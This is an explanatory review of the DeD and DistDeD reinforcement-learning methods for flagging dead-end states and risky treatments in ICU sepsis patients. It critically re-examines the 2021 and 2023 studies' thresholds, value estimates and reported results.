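For their 2021 paper, Fatemi and colleagues built a small grid called LifeGate, in which they chose the dead-ends themselves. The agent can move up, down, left or right, or do nothing. Blue squares are life gates and red squares are death gates, and reaching either ends the run. Grey walls block the agent without harming it.

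On black squares, the agent makes its chosen move with probability 0.6 and otherwise drifts one square to the right. On yellow squares, the agent still has to choose a move at every step, but its choice has no effect. It moves right with probability 0.7 and otherwise stays where it is, until it reaches a death gate. This takes about seven steps on average from five squares away. The yellow squares are therefore dead-ends by construction. The agent receives only its position, not the colours.

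Fatemi and colleagues used Q-learning to estimate the values in the death and recovery copies, and stopped when training was just over 90 per cent complete. The values were −1 in the death copy and 0 in the recovery copy for nearly all the yellow squares and for no others. Thresholds of −0.7 for the death copy and 0.7 for the recovery copy separated most dead-ends from the other squares.

The test missed some dead-ends in the top row of the yellow area, and the top right corner was a false positive in the recovery copy. Fatemi and colleagues attribute these errors to unfinished training and don't give an error rate. A table that starts at 0 can be expected to miss dead-ends until the agent has tried all five moves on a square often enough.

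A made-up corridor shows how thresholds like these arise. It has a life gate at the left end, then three black squares, then the yellow area. The best move is always left, which succeeds with probability 0.6; otherwise the agent drifts right.

| Square | Lowest risk of death | Value in the death copy | Value in the recovery copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beside the life gate | 0.12 | −0.12 | 0.88 |
| Middle | 0.31 | −0.31 | 0.69 |
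| Beside the yellow area | 0.58 | −0.58 | 0.42 |
| Yellow | 1 | −1 | 0 |

Any death threshold between −0.58 and −1 picks out exactly the yellow squares. In a longer corridor, the risk beside the yellow area is higher, but it always stays below two-thirds, so a threshold of −0.7 still works.

However, this depends on the drift. If the drift is 0.5 and there are nine black squares, the risk rises evenly from 0.1 beside the life gate to 0.9 beside the yellow area. A threshold of −0.7 would then wrongly flag the two squares nearest the yellow area, where the agent can still escape with probability 0.2 and 0.1. We therefore can't infer much about where to set a threshold for patients from one that works on LifeGate.

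The recovery threshold of 0.7 adds very little. The two values always differ by 1, so a recovery value below 0.7 is the same as a death value below −0.3, and even the middle square meets that condition.

Fatemi and colleagues also suggest −0.2 as an early-warning threshold on LifeGate. They consider the squares next to the dead-ends the most important ones to flag, since these may offer the last chance to escape. In the corridor, a threshold of −0.2 flags the square beside the yellow area and the middle square, from which the agent still reaches the life gate 69 per cent of the time. The strict threshold they used on patients, −0.25, is much closer to −0.2 than to −0.7, although they applied it to the median treatment instead of the best one.

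Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi used LifeGate again in their 2023 study of the later version of the method.

### A sepsis model with exact answers

ICU-Sepsis is much closer to the medical problem. Choudhary and colleagues built this model from about 17,000 patient records in MIMIC-III. Each state stands for a group of similar patients and has 47 features, such as vital signs and laboratory values. The treatments are again combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses, and the rewards are the same as in the recovery copy. All the transition probabilities are available, so a computer can solve the model directly instead of learning from samples.

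*Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) did this with a model checker, a program that calculates exact probabilities for a system whose rules are known. It can calculate the highest probability of survival that any policy can achieve, which is the value in the recovery copy.

In a dead-end this highest probability is 0, so calculating it for every state of ICU-Sepsis would find all the dead-ends. This needs no threshold, and the result doesn't depend on the precise transition probabilities, because a state is a dead-end exactly when no sequence of possible transitions leads from it to survival.

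But this makes the test very strict for a model built from records. If the transition probabilities come from counting what happened to patients, a single survivor who passed through a state is enough to connect it to survival, unless the modellers discard rare transitions. Each state stands for a group of patients, so exact dead-ends are probably rare, and there may be none, even if many individual patients were beyond help. Any that do appear may just be small groups in which everyone happened to die. It would be more useful to look for states where the highest probability of survival is very low, but that again requires a threshold.

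The answers are also exact only for the model, and its transition probabilities can still cause overestimation. If only two patients received a rare treatment and both survived, the model checker would use a survival probability of 100%.

Gross also trained a policy that achieved the highest possible survival probability in the model, then removed features one at a time to see which ones the policy relied on. It relied mostly on the doses patients had already received and much less on how their condition was changing. Gross suggests that the policy may have learned to continue from earlier doses, which could fail outside the training data despite the perfect score in the model.

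ICU-Sepsis would nevertheless allow a better test of DeD than LifeGate does. Researchers could use it to generate artificial patient records in which treatments are chosen as clinicians choose them. They could then train the D-network and the R-network on those records and compare every flag with the exact answer. This would measure how many dangers the method misses when it learns only from recorded treatments.

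### Coverage and hidden causes

In the LifeGate experiment, the agent could return to a square as often as necessary and try all five moves, so it was not learning from a fixed set of records. The experiment therefore confirms that Theorem 1 works as expected when the estimates are good, but it did not test how good the estimates from hospital records are.

The agent's two coordinates are also a complete state, so two agents on the same square have the same chances. That isn't true of two patients with the same 64 numbers. Suppose many agents are on the middle square of the corridor, and half of them have an invisible defect that makes death certain. The average risk is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.31, or about 0.65. A threshold of −0.7 doesn't flag the square, although half the agents are in a dead-end and the other half have a risk of only 0.31.

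Finally, nothing hidden influences the agent's choices on LifeGate, so any difference between the outcomes of two moves is due to the moves. Clinicians choose treatments partly based on things the database doesn't record, such as how ill a patient looks, so a treatment they give mostly to sicker patients can appear to cause deaths that the illness caused. ICU-Sepsis has the same problem because its transition probabilities come from those clinicians' decisions, and solving the model exactly does not remove it.

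## The 2021 study of 19,611 sepsis patients

Fatemi and colleagues applied DeD to the MIMIC-III records of 19,611 sepsis patients. They trained three neural networks on three-quarters of these patients, then counted how often the method raised a warning for patients not used in training. Nobody knows which of these patients were in a dead-end, so the results can only show how warnings relate to deaths.

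### The patients

The study covers adults who met the Sepsis-3 definition during their first stay in intensive care and had at least 12 hours of data. Microsoft's blog post on the study, *Using reinforcement learning to identify high-risk states and treatments in healthcare*, gives the observation window as 72 hours, from 24 hours before the presumed start of sepsis to 48 hours after it, so each record has at most 18 four-hour steps. About 91 per cent of the patients got fluids, 29 per cent got vasopressors and 48 per cent were on a ventilator at some point.

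Of these patients, 17,730 survived and 1,881 (9.6 per cent) died. A patient counts as dead only if death came within 48 hours of the last observation, so someone who died a week after it counts as a survivor. "24 hours before death" in the paper therefore means 24 hours before the last recorded state.

Many measurements were missing. The researchers filled the gaps with values from similar observations, or with the average over all patients when they found no similar observations. They then rescaled every variable to the same spread.

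The researchers used 75 per cent of the patients for training (14,179 survivors and 1,509 who died) and 5 per cent for validation. All the results below come from testing on the remaining 20 per cent (2,660 survivors and 282 who died).

### From measurements to a state

The first network turns a patient's history into the 64 numbers that serve as the state. At each step its input is 69 numbers: the 44 measurements, plus 25 entries that mark which treatment the patient got in the previous step. The network is *recurrent*, meaning it combines each new input with its own output from the step before, so information from hour 4 can still affect the state at hour 40.

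To train it, Fatemi and colleagues attached a second part that takes the state and the next treatment and predicts the next 44 measurements. They then adjusted both parts to reduce the prediction errors. They tried states of 4 to 256 numbers and chose 64 because it predicted the next measurements well.

This stage trains the network without data on which patients died. The network keeps what helps to predict the next four hours, and since all variables have the same spread, an error in sodium counts as much as an equal error in lactate. The state could therefore lose information that matters for survival but barely helps to predict the next measurements, and the other two networks would have no access to it.

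### Training with extra deaths

The D-network and the R-network each take the 64 numbers, pass them through one layer of 64 units and output 25 values, one for each treatment. Both learn by double Q-learning without a discount factor. For most transitions, the D-network's target is the value of the next state, but for a transition to death it is −1.

Transitions to death are rare, because each patient who died contributes only one. The training data contain 1,509, or about 0.6 per cent of all transitions if the records average 15 steps. Most random batches of 64 would contain none. Fatemi and colleagues therefore fill each batch with 62 transitions from all the data and two from a separate store of deaths only. Assuming the same average length, each death then appears in training about six times as often as any other transition.

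This helps the networks learn what precedes a death, but it distorts the values. Suppose patients in some state have a true chance $p$ of dying in the next four hours, and each death counts $w$ times. A network that minimises its average squared error will then settle at an estimated risk of

$$\frac{wp}{wp + 1 - p}.$$

With $w = 6$, a true risk of 5 per cent becomes an estimate of 24 per cent. The Bellman equation carries these inflated values back to earlier states, where they add up. A patient with a 1 per cent risk at each of ten steps has a total risk of about 10 per cent, but an estimated risk of about 44 per cent.

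The formula doesn't change a risk of 0 or 1. If everyone in a state dies, the estimate is 1 with or without the extra deaths, so a true dead-end keeps its value of −1. Only the risks in between come out too high, and all the thresholds in the study are in that range. Overestimating values has the opposite effect, making risks look too low. We can't determine from the theory which of the two errors is larger.

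*Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning* uses a similar training procedure, which it describes as amplifying the conditions that lead to bad outcomes, so the same caution applies.

### The median treatment

In the theory, a state's value is the value of its best treatment. For real patients, Fatemi and colleagues instead use the median value of the 25 treatments.

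The researchers rate a state by the median risk of its treatments because the lowest estimate is the most likely to be wrong. Suppose 23 treatments in some state have a risk of death of 0.9, and the network extrapolates a risk of 0.05 for two others that nobody ever tried there. The state would look safe if judged by its best treatment, but the median is still 0.9, and a few bad estimates cannot change it much.

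The median can also be too high. If five treatments have a risk of 0.05 and the other twenty have a risk of 0.4, the median is 0.4, although a clinician could choose one of the five. This may well happen in practice, because 20 of the 25 combinations include a vasopressor and 71 per cent of the patients never received one. When a patient's blood pressure is stable, the median depends mostly on treatments that no clinician would consider, and the network has to estimate their values from other, usually sicker, patients.

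A warning about a state therefore means that most, but not necessarily all, dose combinations have poor estimates. The definition of a dead-end requires all of them to.

### Red and yellow flags

A treatment gets a *red flag* if its value is at or below −0.25 in the D-network and at or below 0.75 in the R-network. A state gets a red flag if the median values meet the same two conditions. The looser *yellow flag* uses −0.15 and 0.85. For both flags, the R-network threshold is 1 plus the D-network threshold, so the two conditions would always agree if the networks were exact.

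Under the theory, a value of −0.25 means that at least 25 per cent of patients will die after the treatment, even with the best care from then on, which is far from certain death. The invented patient's litre of fluid at hour 0, with a 0.75 chance of recovery, would just reach the threshold for a red flag, even though it was the best treatment available to her.

Fatemi and colleagues chose the thresholds by comparing histograms of the values for survivors and for those who died. A stricter threshold gives fewer false alarms but more missed deaths, so the red thresholds are a compromise, although the paper says they minimise both false positives and false negatives. The histograms came from the test patients, and the researchers then measured the flags on the same patients. The reported rates are therefore probably too favourable, though the effect should be modest because there were so few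 numbers to tune. The 2023 follow-up used validation patients to choose its thresholds.

### Flags on the test patients

The table shows the percentage of patients with a flag at each time before the last recorded state. "Treatments" are those the patients received, and the yellow figures exclude states that were already red. Each row includes only patients whose records go back that far. Fatemi and colleagues don't give the sizes of these groups, but the percentages for patients who died fit the numbers in the second column.

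| Hours before the end | Patients who died (inferred) | Red treatments: died / survived | Red states: died / survived | Yellow states: died / survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | 108 | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.2% | 2.8% / 0.0% |
| 48 | 185 | 2.7% / 0.7% | 2.7% / 0.2% | 9.7% / 1.5% |
| 24 | 246 | 12.2% / 0.6% | 10.6% / 0.1% | 13.4% / 1.4% |
| 12 | 258 | 12.8% / 0.4% | 14.7% / 0.2% | 17.1% / 1.7% |
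| 8 | 269 | 13.4% / 0.6% | 17.8% / 0.2% | 15.6% / 1.5% |
| 4 | 273 | 20.1% / 0.5% | 22.0% / 0.3% | 17.6% / 1.5% |

Red flags are much more common among patients who died, and they become more common as the end approaches. Four hours before the end, about 60 patients who died were in a red state, compared with about eight survivors. Nearly nine in ten patients in a red state at that point died, compared with about one in ten patients overall. This is good evidence that red flags identify very sick patients, but not that those patients were in dead-ends, which no record can show.

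The earliest warnings are based on very few patients. Fatemi and colleagues conclude from the figures at 48 hours that 2.7 per cent of those who died had already entered "unavoidable dead-end trajectories". That is five of 185 patients, too few to show that dead-ends begin two days before the end. The 0.2 per cent of survivors given the same warning could be as many as six patients.

Some of the rise over time may also occur because the rows include different patients. Patients with short records appear only in the later rows of the table, and some of them were probably dying quickly.

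The 12.2 per cent figure at 24 hours became the study's best-known result. MIT News' *Machine-learning system flags remedies that might do more harm than good* reported that about 12 per cent of the treatments given to patients who died were detrimental. That figure covers one four-hour step and amounts to about 30 treatments. Up to 17 patients who survived also received a red-flagged treatment in that step, so as many as a third of the flagged treatments went to survivors.

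"Detrimental" is also a stronger word than the flag justifies, because the flag marks a high risk after a treatment without comparing it to the risk after other treatments. If all 25 treatments in a state have a risk of 0.4, every one of them gets a flag, including the best. At 24 hours, red treatments (12.2 per cent) were only slightly more common than red states (10.6 per cent), so many red treatments may have gone to patients for whom most treatments had a flag. Finding out whether any of them caused harm would take a different kind of evidence.

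### Do the two networks agree?

The two networks often disagreed. In the last four-hour step, the D-network put 29.7 per cent of the treatments given to dying patients below the red threshold, but the R-network confirmed this for only 20.1 per cent of the treatments. The R-network therefore did not confirm about a third of the D-network's warnings. It would have confirmed all of them if both networks' values had been exact.

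The networks' disagreement can be used to reduce false alarms. Requiring both networks to agree reduced red treatments among survivors from 1.2 to 0.5 per cent, or about 19 fewer false alarms, but it also removed about 26 warnings about patients who died. For states, it removed perhaps five false alarms and about 12 warnings about deaths.

The yellow flags allow a rough check on whether the values work as probabilities. In theory, a yellow-flagged treatment carries a risk of roughly 15 to 25 per cent. In the last step, about 44 patients who died and about 45 survivors had received one, so about half of them died. At each earlier time from 48 hours on, at least 30 per cent of the patients who had received one died.

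The values assume the best possible later care, but patients got ordinary care, which could explain part of this gap at 48 or 24 hours. In the last step, however, almost no later care is left to improve. It therefore seems likely that overestimation outweighed the effect of the extra deaths in training, leaving the networks' values too optimistic. The flags can still separate groups of patients, but a value of −0.25 does not mean that a particular patient has a 25 per cent risk.

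### Deaths without a warning

Four hours before their last record, 22.0 per cent of the patients who died were in a red state and 17.6 per cent in a yellow one. The other 60 per cent had no flag. MIT News reports that between 20 and 40 per cent of the patients who died had at least one yellow flag at some point. By that count, DeD gave no warning for the other 60 to 80 per cent.

Thresholds that rarely flag survivors also miss many of the patients who die, which fits the prediction that overestimation leads to missed dangers. The looser yellow threshold helps, but at 24 hours the two colours together still cover 24 per cent of those who died. Fatemi and colleagues show how the SOFA score changed around the flags, but they don't report how many deaths SOFA or an ordinary mortality model would have caught at the same rate of false alarms. So we can't tell from this study whether DeD catches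 more deaths than simpler tools do.

The missed deaths also weaken one of their arguments. They report that 89.3 per cent of the patients who died had no flag in their first eight hours, and take this as a sign that these patients could still have been saved when they arrived. That may well be true, but most of these patients had no flag in their last four hours either, so the absence of a flag is poor evidence that a patient can still be saved.

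The duration of a flag is more informative. In theory a patient never leaves a dead-end, so the red flag for a real one should stay on until death. Of the patients who died, 13.9 per cent were flagged red throughout their last eight hours and 5 per cent throughout their last 24 hours. At some point in their stay, 32.6 per cent of the patients who died were flagged red for more than eight hours without a break, compared with 0.5 per cent of survivors.

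That last figure is hard to reconcile with the table, in which only 22 per cent of the patients who died were in a red state at the last step. Either a fair number of them were in a red state for hours and then left it, or the figure counts some patients more than once, which is possible because the underlying chart counts patients separately for each length of red spell. If patients did leave the red state, either the flag had not marked a true dead-end or the estimates were too unstable to show one.

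### The first flag

Fatemi and colleagues also aligned patients by the time of their first flag of either colour and averaged their measurements, treatments and values over the 24 hours before it and the 16 hours after. The analysis included only patients with enough data on both sides of the flag, 74 who died and 77 who survived.

The averages show the following pattern:

- Up to the flag, survivors and those who died had similar values and similar SOFA scores.
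- Values began to fall 4 to 8 hours before the flag. Blood pressure and other vital signs got worse at about the same time, and doses of fluid and vasopressor rose sharply.
- After the flag, values recovered slightly in both groups. They then collapsed in the patients who died and went on improving in the survivors.
- The treatments that patients received had lower values than the fifth-best of the 25 available, including in patients who survived.

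The researchers conclude that DeD finds a critical point in a patient's care and that better treatments were available at that point. They also argue that the similarity between the two groups before the flag "rejects the argument that survivors and nonsurvivors are inherently different".

Much of this pattern would appear even if the flags had no medical meaning. A first flag marks the first time a patient's values cross a threshold. If we line up any set of fluctuating series at their first crossings, their average will be higher beforehand, drop at the crossing and then recover a little, because an unusually low reading tends to be followed by a less extreme one. A similar pattern should appear at any other threshold, and the researchers did find one at −0.10 and −0.05.

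The two groups looked similar before the flag for a related reason. Everyone in the analysis had gone at least 24 hours without a flag, so nobody in either group could have had very low values in both networks during that time. This selection makes the groups look alike on the networks' values, but they could still differ in ways that the 64 numbers don't capture. Their similar SOFA scores are better evidence, because SOFA played no part in setting the threshold, but SOFA is a coarse score. Divergence after the flag is also to be expected, because one group consists of people who are about to die.

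The gap between the given treatment and the fifth-best comes partly from sorting noisy estimates. If all 25 treatments in some state carried the same risk of 0.30, and the network's estimates had random errors with a standard deviation of 0.05, the fifth-best would appear to have a risk of about 0.255. Any treatment a clinician chose would, on average, look worse than the fifth-best. Fatemi and colleagues reduce this problem by using the fifth-best value rather than the best, but they don't remove it. The gap would be convincing only if it were clearly larger than the errors in the estimates, and they give no measure of those errors.

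### Did the warning come before the clinicians noticed?

Taylor Killian, one of the researchers, told MIT News that the model is "almost eight hours ahead of a doctor's recognition of a patient's deterioration". The first-flag analysis only weakly supports this. The 4 to 8 hours are the time between the fall in the values and the flag. According to the paper, the fall coincides with the sharp increase in fluids and vasopressors, so clinicians were apparently already responding when the values fell, before the flag.

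The clinicians' response may have caused part of the drop. Each state includes the previous treatment, and the patients in the records who got vasopressors were sicker. Starting a vasopressor therefore makes a patient's state more like the states that often preceded death, and this alone can lower the values. DeD would then be detecting a clinician's judgement that the patient was getting worse. A test of early warning would need to measure the time from a flag to the first recorded sign of concern for each patient, and include patients who were never flagged.

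### What the researchers themselves caution

Fatemi and colleagues acknowledge that the networks are probably still extrapolating to treatments with little data, even with the median. They used double Q-learning for simplicity and expect that newer offline methods could improve the results considerably. They didn't examine whether the flags work equally well for different groups of patients, such as men and women, or how much the flags depend on particular measurements. The study used one hospital's records, and no clinicians reviewed the advice on which treatments to avoid. The researchers also leave open how to separate the effect of a treatment from the reasons for giving it.

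The researchers suggest adding information on patients' illnesses before intensive care, and on specific drugs and doses. According to MIT News, they also planned to estimate how uncertain each value is, which would address the problem with the fifth-best treatment.

Microsoft's blog post states that DeD "provably requires exponentially less data than the standard methods", which is a stronger claim than any in the paper. The paper's appendix claims a saving in computation, not in the number of patient records.

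Fatemi and colleagues intend the method to assist clinicians, not replace them. They write that nobody should use it on its own to deny a patient treatment, and that even a red flag is not a mathematical dead-end. Microsoft rules out clinical use until the method has been tested further, including for how its flags affect clinicians' decisions and patients' outcomes. This study did not examine those effects.

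## The 2023 study and the price of earlier warnings

DeD gave no warning for most of the patients who died. Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi attribute this to overly optimistic value estimates, and in *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning* they propose Distributional Dead-end Discovery (DistDeD). It predicts a range of outcomes for each treatment and judges the treatment by the worst of them. It also lowers the estimated values of treatments that are rare in the records. They report that DistDeD warns 10 hours earlier than DeD on average and improves detection by 20 per cent. DistDeD separates survivors from non-survivors better, but judging treatments by their worst outcomes probably contributes little to this, and the earliest warnings also go to most of the survivors.

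### Judging a treatment by its worst outcomes

DeD's networks give one number for each treatment, the expected total reward. DistDeD uses *implicit quantile networks*, which take an extra input, a number between 0 and 1. For an input of 0.1, the network estimates the 10th percentile of the total reward, and for 0.5 it estimates the median. A thousand random inputs therefore produce a thousand sample outcomes for each treatment. Training still uses the Bellman equation, but the samples for a treatment now have to match the reward plus the samples for the next state.

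The conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average of the worst fraction α of these outcomes. For α = 0.35, Killian and colleagues sort the thousand samples and average the lowest 350. With α = 1, they average all thousand, which gives the same kind of value as DeD.

The flags work as in DeD, with CVaR in place of the expected value. The average of the worst outcomes can't exceed the average of all outcomes, so the cap $\pi(s,a) \le 1 + \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha$ is at least as strict as DeD's. The cap therefore still guarantees treatment security if the values are exact.

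### What CVaR does when there are only two outcomes

In this study the total reward in the death copy is either −1 or 0, and that makes CVaR much simpler than it looks. Let $p$ be the probability of death after a treatment. If $p$ is at least α, the worst fraction α consists entirely of deaths, so its average is −1. If $p$ is smaller, the worst fraction contains all the deaths and some survivors, and its average is $-p/\alpha$. Together,

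$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = -\min\left(1, \frac{p}{\alpha}\right).$$

For example, if 50 of the thousand samples are deaths and α is 0.1, the worst hundred samples contain 50 deaths and 50 survivors, so the CVaR is −0.5.

The exact CVaR is therefore the probability of death on a different scale. If one patient has a higher risk than another, no choice of α can reverse their order, though it can create ties, because every risk of α or more gets the value −1. The recovery copy gives the same result plus 1. Taking the median over 25 treatments doesn't change this, since the rescaling keeps the treatments in order too. With exact values, DistDeD could not separate survivors from non-survivors any better than DeD at any α, so any improvement in practice must come from better estimates.

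The ties also weaken the link to dead-ends. The invented patient's best treatment at hour 0, a litre of fluid, had a risk of 0.25. With α = 0.1, its CVaR is −1, and so is the CVaR of the other 24 treatments, which are at least as risky. All 25 therefore have a cap of 0, as they would in a dead-end. Under Theorem 1, a value of −1 meant that a treatment was certain to lead to death or a dead-end, but a CVaR of −1 here means a risk of at least 10 per cent.

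Killian and colleagues compare warning times using thresholds of −0.5 and 0.5. By the formula, a flag then requires a risk of at least α/2, which is 50 per cent for α = 1 but only 5 per cent for α = 0.1. Dividing by a small α also magnifies errors in the estimates. At α = 0.1, an error of two percentage points in $p$ changes the CVaR by 0.2. Yoo and Woo (2025), in *Model Risk-Sensitive Offline Reinforcement Learning*, note more generally that minor errors in the estimated return can cause large errors in the estimated risk.

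A range of predicted outcomes reflects chance but not the uncertainty that comes from having little data, so it doesn't protect against treatments with few records. Suppose two patients got a rare treatment and both recovered. A network that fits these records perfectly predicts recovery in every sample, so the worst tenth of the samples is as good as the rest.

CVaR would add information if the outcomes were graded, for example by how much lasting disability patients have. Two treatments could then have the same average outcome but very different worst cases. Killian and colleagues list their use of a single yes-or-no outcome at the end of the stay among the study's limitations.

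### The conservative penalty

The other change deals with overestimation directly. Conservative Q-learning adds a penalty to the training error, multiplied by a weight β. Shirali, Schubert and Alaa (2023), in *Pruning the Way to Reliable Policies*, use the same penalty for sepsis treatment. For one recorded step, in which a patient in state $s$ got treatment $a$, its usual form is

$$\log \sum_{a'} e^{Q(s,a')} - Q(s,a).$$

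The sum covers all 25 treatments. The penalty shrinks when their estimates fall and when the estimate for the treatment the patient actually got rises. The two effects roughly cancel for treatments that patients in a state often get, but the downward push is stronger for treatments they rarely get.

We can calculate the size of the effect in a simple case, with a table instead of a network and half the squared error as the training error. Let $b$ be the share of patients in the state who got the treatment, and $\sigma$ the treatment's share of the sum above. The estimate then settles at

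$$Q = Q_{\text{data}} - \beta\left(\frac{\sigma}{b} - 1\right),$$

where $Q_{\text{data}}$ is the value that the Bellman equation would give without the penalty. Suppose all 25 treatments in some state are harmless, with a true value of 0 in the death copy, and clinicians give one of them to only one patient in a hundred. With the weight that Killian and colleagues chose, β = 0.035, the estimate for that treatment settles at about −0.09. It appears to kill 9 per cent of patients.

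If nobody tried the treatment, there are no outcomes to pull the estimate back up, so the penalty pushes it down to −1, the bottom of the scale. A harmless treatment that nobody tried then looks as deadly as one that always kills. In a neural network the estimate may not fall that far, because it also depends on similar states where patients did get the treatment. But it is still pushed too low, which is the opposite of DeD's usual error.

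This is a reasonable choice for a system that recommends treatments, since it discourages recommendations without evidence. It is less suitable for a warning system, because a warning against an untried treatment looks the same as a warning against one that killed most of the patients who got it. The R-network cannot filter out these false alarms, because its training includes the same penalty.

The penalty can also affect the warnings about states. As in 2021, the median depends mostly on combinations with a vasopressor, which nearly two-thirds of the new patients never received. If the penalty lowers the estimates for all these combinations, the method can flag a state even though the usual treatment is safe.

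The formula also raises, by up to β per step, the estimate for a treatment whose share $b$ is larger than $\sigma$, and the Bellman equation passes this increase back to earlier states. So the penalised values are not guaranteed to be too low for every treatment, which Proposition 1 would require.

### Three steps earlier on LifeGate

Killian and colleagues first compared the two methods on LifeGate. They trained both on a million random moves and designed three routes through the grid, two of which pass through the dead-end area. In 10,000 runs along these two routes, DistDeD gave its warning an average of three steps earlier than DeD.

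Much of this lead could come from the thresholds. DeD's threshold was −0.15, a risk of 15 per cent, while DistDeD's was −0.5 with α = 0.1, a risk of only 5 per cent. With exact values, DistDeD would never warn later than DeD and would usually warn earlier. In the made-up corridor, the 5 per cent setting would flag even the square beside the life gate, where the risk is 12 per cent. The average lead does not measure how often DistDeD warns an agent that is in little danger, but LifeGate would be a good place to test this.

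The experiment exposes a real fault in DeD, which flagged the danger only once the agent was well inside the dead-end area. On a square directly to the left of that area, the agent drifts into it at least 40 per cent of the time, whichever move it chooses. The square's true value is therefore −0.4 or lower, and a threshold of −0.15 should easily flag it. DeD's estimates must have been far too high. The random moves included every option many times, so the overestimation must come from the training rather than from untried moves.

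### The new patients

The hospital study uses MIMIC-IV data on patients from 2008 to 2019. Killian and colleagues selected adults with sepsis by nearly the same rules as in the 2021 study but included only those in the medical intensive care unit. This left 6,188 patients, of whom 836 (13.5 per cent) died within 48 hours of their last observation.

The main difference from 2021 is that each step lasts one hour instead of four. Hourly steps keep more detail but leave more gaps in the data. The researchers set missing values to zero, which is the average after rescaling, and added a marker for each measurement showing whether it had been taken. A different kind of network, a neural controlled differential equation, then turned the patient's history into a state of 55 numbers. It models the patient's condition as changing continuously, so it can handle measurements taken at irregular times.

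This network's listed input has 42 entries, the same as the number of measurements. Unlike in 2021, then, the state apparently does not include earlier doses. In that case, a patient whose blood pressure is normal only because of a high dose of vasopressor can have much the same state as a patient with normal pressure and no drugs.

The test group has 167 patients who died and about 1,070 who survived. New DeD networks were trained on the same patients and states as DistDeD's, so this study is also a second test of DeD. The second test isn't independent of the first, because the databases used in the two studies come from the same Boston hospital and overlap from 2008 to 2012, and Killian worked on both studies.

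### Where the improvement came from

Killian and colleagues compared the methods at 100 threshold settings, so that the results wouldn't depend on a single one. At each setting, they recorded the share of survivors and of non-survivors who got a flag at any point in their stay. They summarise the results as an AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a random patient who died has a more alarming score than a random survivor. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. They also tested each of the two changes without the other.

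| | One average per treatment | Range of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Without the penalty | 0.663 (DeD) | 0.774 |
| With the penalty | 0.769 | 0.791 (DistDeD) |

Either change alone, the penalty or the quantile networks, achieves more than four-fifths of the total improvement, and adding the other contributes only about 0.02 more. This is probably because both mostly correct the same fault, DeD's overestimation. We would expect this of the penalty, but since CVaR can't improve the ranking when there are only two outcomes, the quantile networks must help for some other reason. Perhaps training a network to learn a thousand possible outcomes is steadier than training it to learn one average.

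Part of the gap may also come from differences in tuning rather than from either change. The researchers describe 100 rounds of automatic tuning for DistDeD's networks and its penalty. DeD's networks were larger and had a higher learning rate, and they may have been tuned less.

With 167 deaths, the AUC has a standard error of roughly 0.02. The gap between DeD and the other three methods is too large to be due to chance, but the differences among those three may well be due to chance. The paper is inconsistent about whether 0.791 is the average over all settings of α or the result for the best one. If it is the best of 50 settings on the test patients, it is slightly too favourable.

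The "20 per cent" in the abstract is the relative increase in AUC from 0.663 to 0.791, not an increase in the number of deaths detected. It may understate the gain, since random guessing already gives an AUC of 0.5. The AUC also doesn't measure how early a warning comes, because a flag in the last hour counts as much as one two days before death. The study compares DistDeD only with DeD and the two partial versions, so we still don't know whether either method is better than an ordinary mortality score.

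### A stronger penalty and less data

The penalty works only within a narrow range. When Killian and colleagues raised β from 0.035 to 0.1 or more, performance fell sharply, and above 0.2 DistDeD did worse than DeD at every setting of α. (One passage gives the best weight as 0.35, which is probably a misprint, since the paper has 0.035 everywhere else.)

The formula for the simple case suggests why. With β = 0.4, the harmless treatment that one patient in a hundred received would have an estimated risk of about 54 per cent. At that setting, the values mostly measure how often clinicians use a treatment, not its outcomes. A hospital using DistDeD would have to tune β on its own records, and only 42 patients in this study's validation group had died.

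The researchers also retrained both methods on random parts of the training data.

| Share of training data | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeD | 0.535 | 0.608 | 0.644 | 0.644 | 0.663 |
| DistDeD | 0.685 | 0.706 | 0.699 | 0.702 | 0.791 |

DistDeD is better in every column. With a tenth of the data, which includes about 63 deaths, it does slightly better than DeD with all of it. However, the networks that produce the states were apparently not retrained, so they had learned from every training patient.

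The researchers write that DistDeD's performance falls less sharply than DeD's as the training data shrinks, but this is true only with 10 per cent of it. With three-quarters of the data, DistDeD loses 0.089 and DeD only 0.019. DistDeD gains nothing between 25 and 75 per cent, then jumps by 0.09 with the last quarter. More data rarely helps so abruptly, so the settings may suit the full training set particularly well, or the full result may be partly luck. If DistDeD's usual performance is closer to 0.70, its advantage over DeD is around 0.05, less than half of the reported gap.

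### Counting the alarms

The table below gives the number of patients who never got a flag at each fixed threshold, calculated from the percentages in the paper's appendix. The second column is the risk of death, for the median treatment, that would trigger a flag if the estimates were exact.

| Method | Risk that should trigger a flag | Deaths with a flag (of 167) | Survivors with a flag (of about 1,070) | Share of flagged patients who died |
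|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeD | 15% | 68 (41%) | 118 (11%) | 37% |
| DistDeD, α = 1 | 50% | 97 (58%) | 175 (16%) | 36% |
| DistDeD, α = 0.5 | 25% | 129 (77%) | 364 (34%) | 26% |
| DistDeD, α = 0.3 | 15% | 141 (84%) | 488 (46%) | 22% |
| DistDeD, α = 0.1 | 5% | 152 (91%) | 745 (70%) | 17% |
| DistDeD, α = 0.05 | 2.5% | 159 (95%) | 856 (80%) | 16% |

DistDeD looks best at α = 1. It flags 29 more of the patients who died than DeD does, and about the same share of its flagged patients die. This is an improvement, but CVaR at α = 1 is the plain average, so the improvement doesn't come from focusing on worst-case outcomes.

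At α = 0.1, DistDeD flags nine in ten of the patients who died but also seven in ten of those who survived. Of the 897 flagged patients, 17 per cent died, compared with 13.5 per cent of all patients, so a clinician would have learned very little from a flag.

Lowering α from 1 to 0.1 flags 625 more patients, of whom 55 died. Among 625 patients picked at random from those not flagged at α = 1, about 45 would have died. The change therefore adds 570 false alarms while flagging only about ten more patients who died than random selection would.

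The absence of a flag is more useful. At α = 0.1, 341 patients were never flagged, and 15 of them (4 per cent) died, compared with about 9 per cent of the patients DeD did not flag. A very sensitive setting could therefore help to identify patients who are probably safe, although the researchers do not propose it for that purpose.

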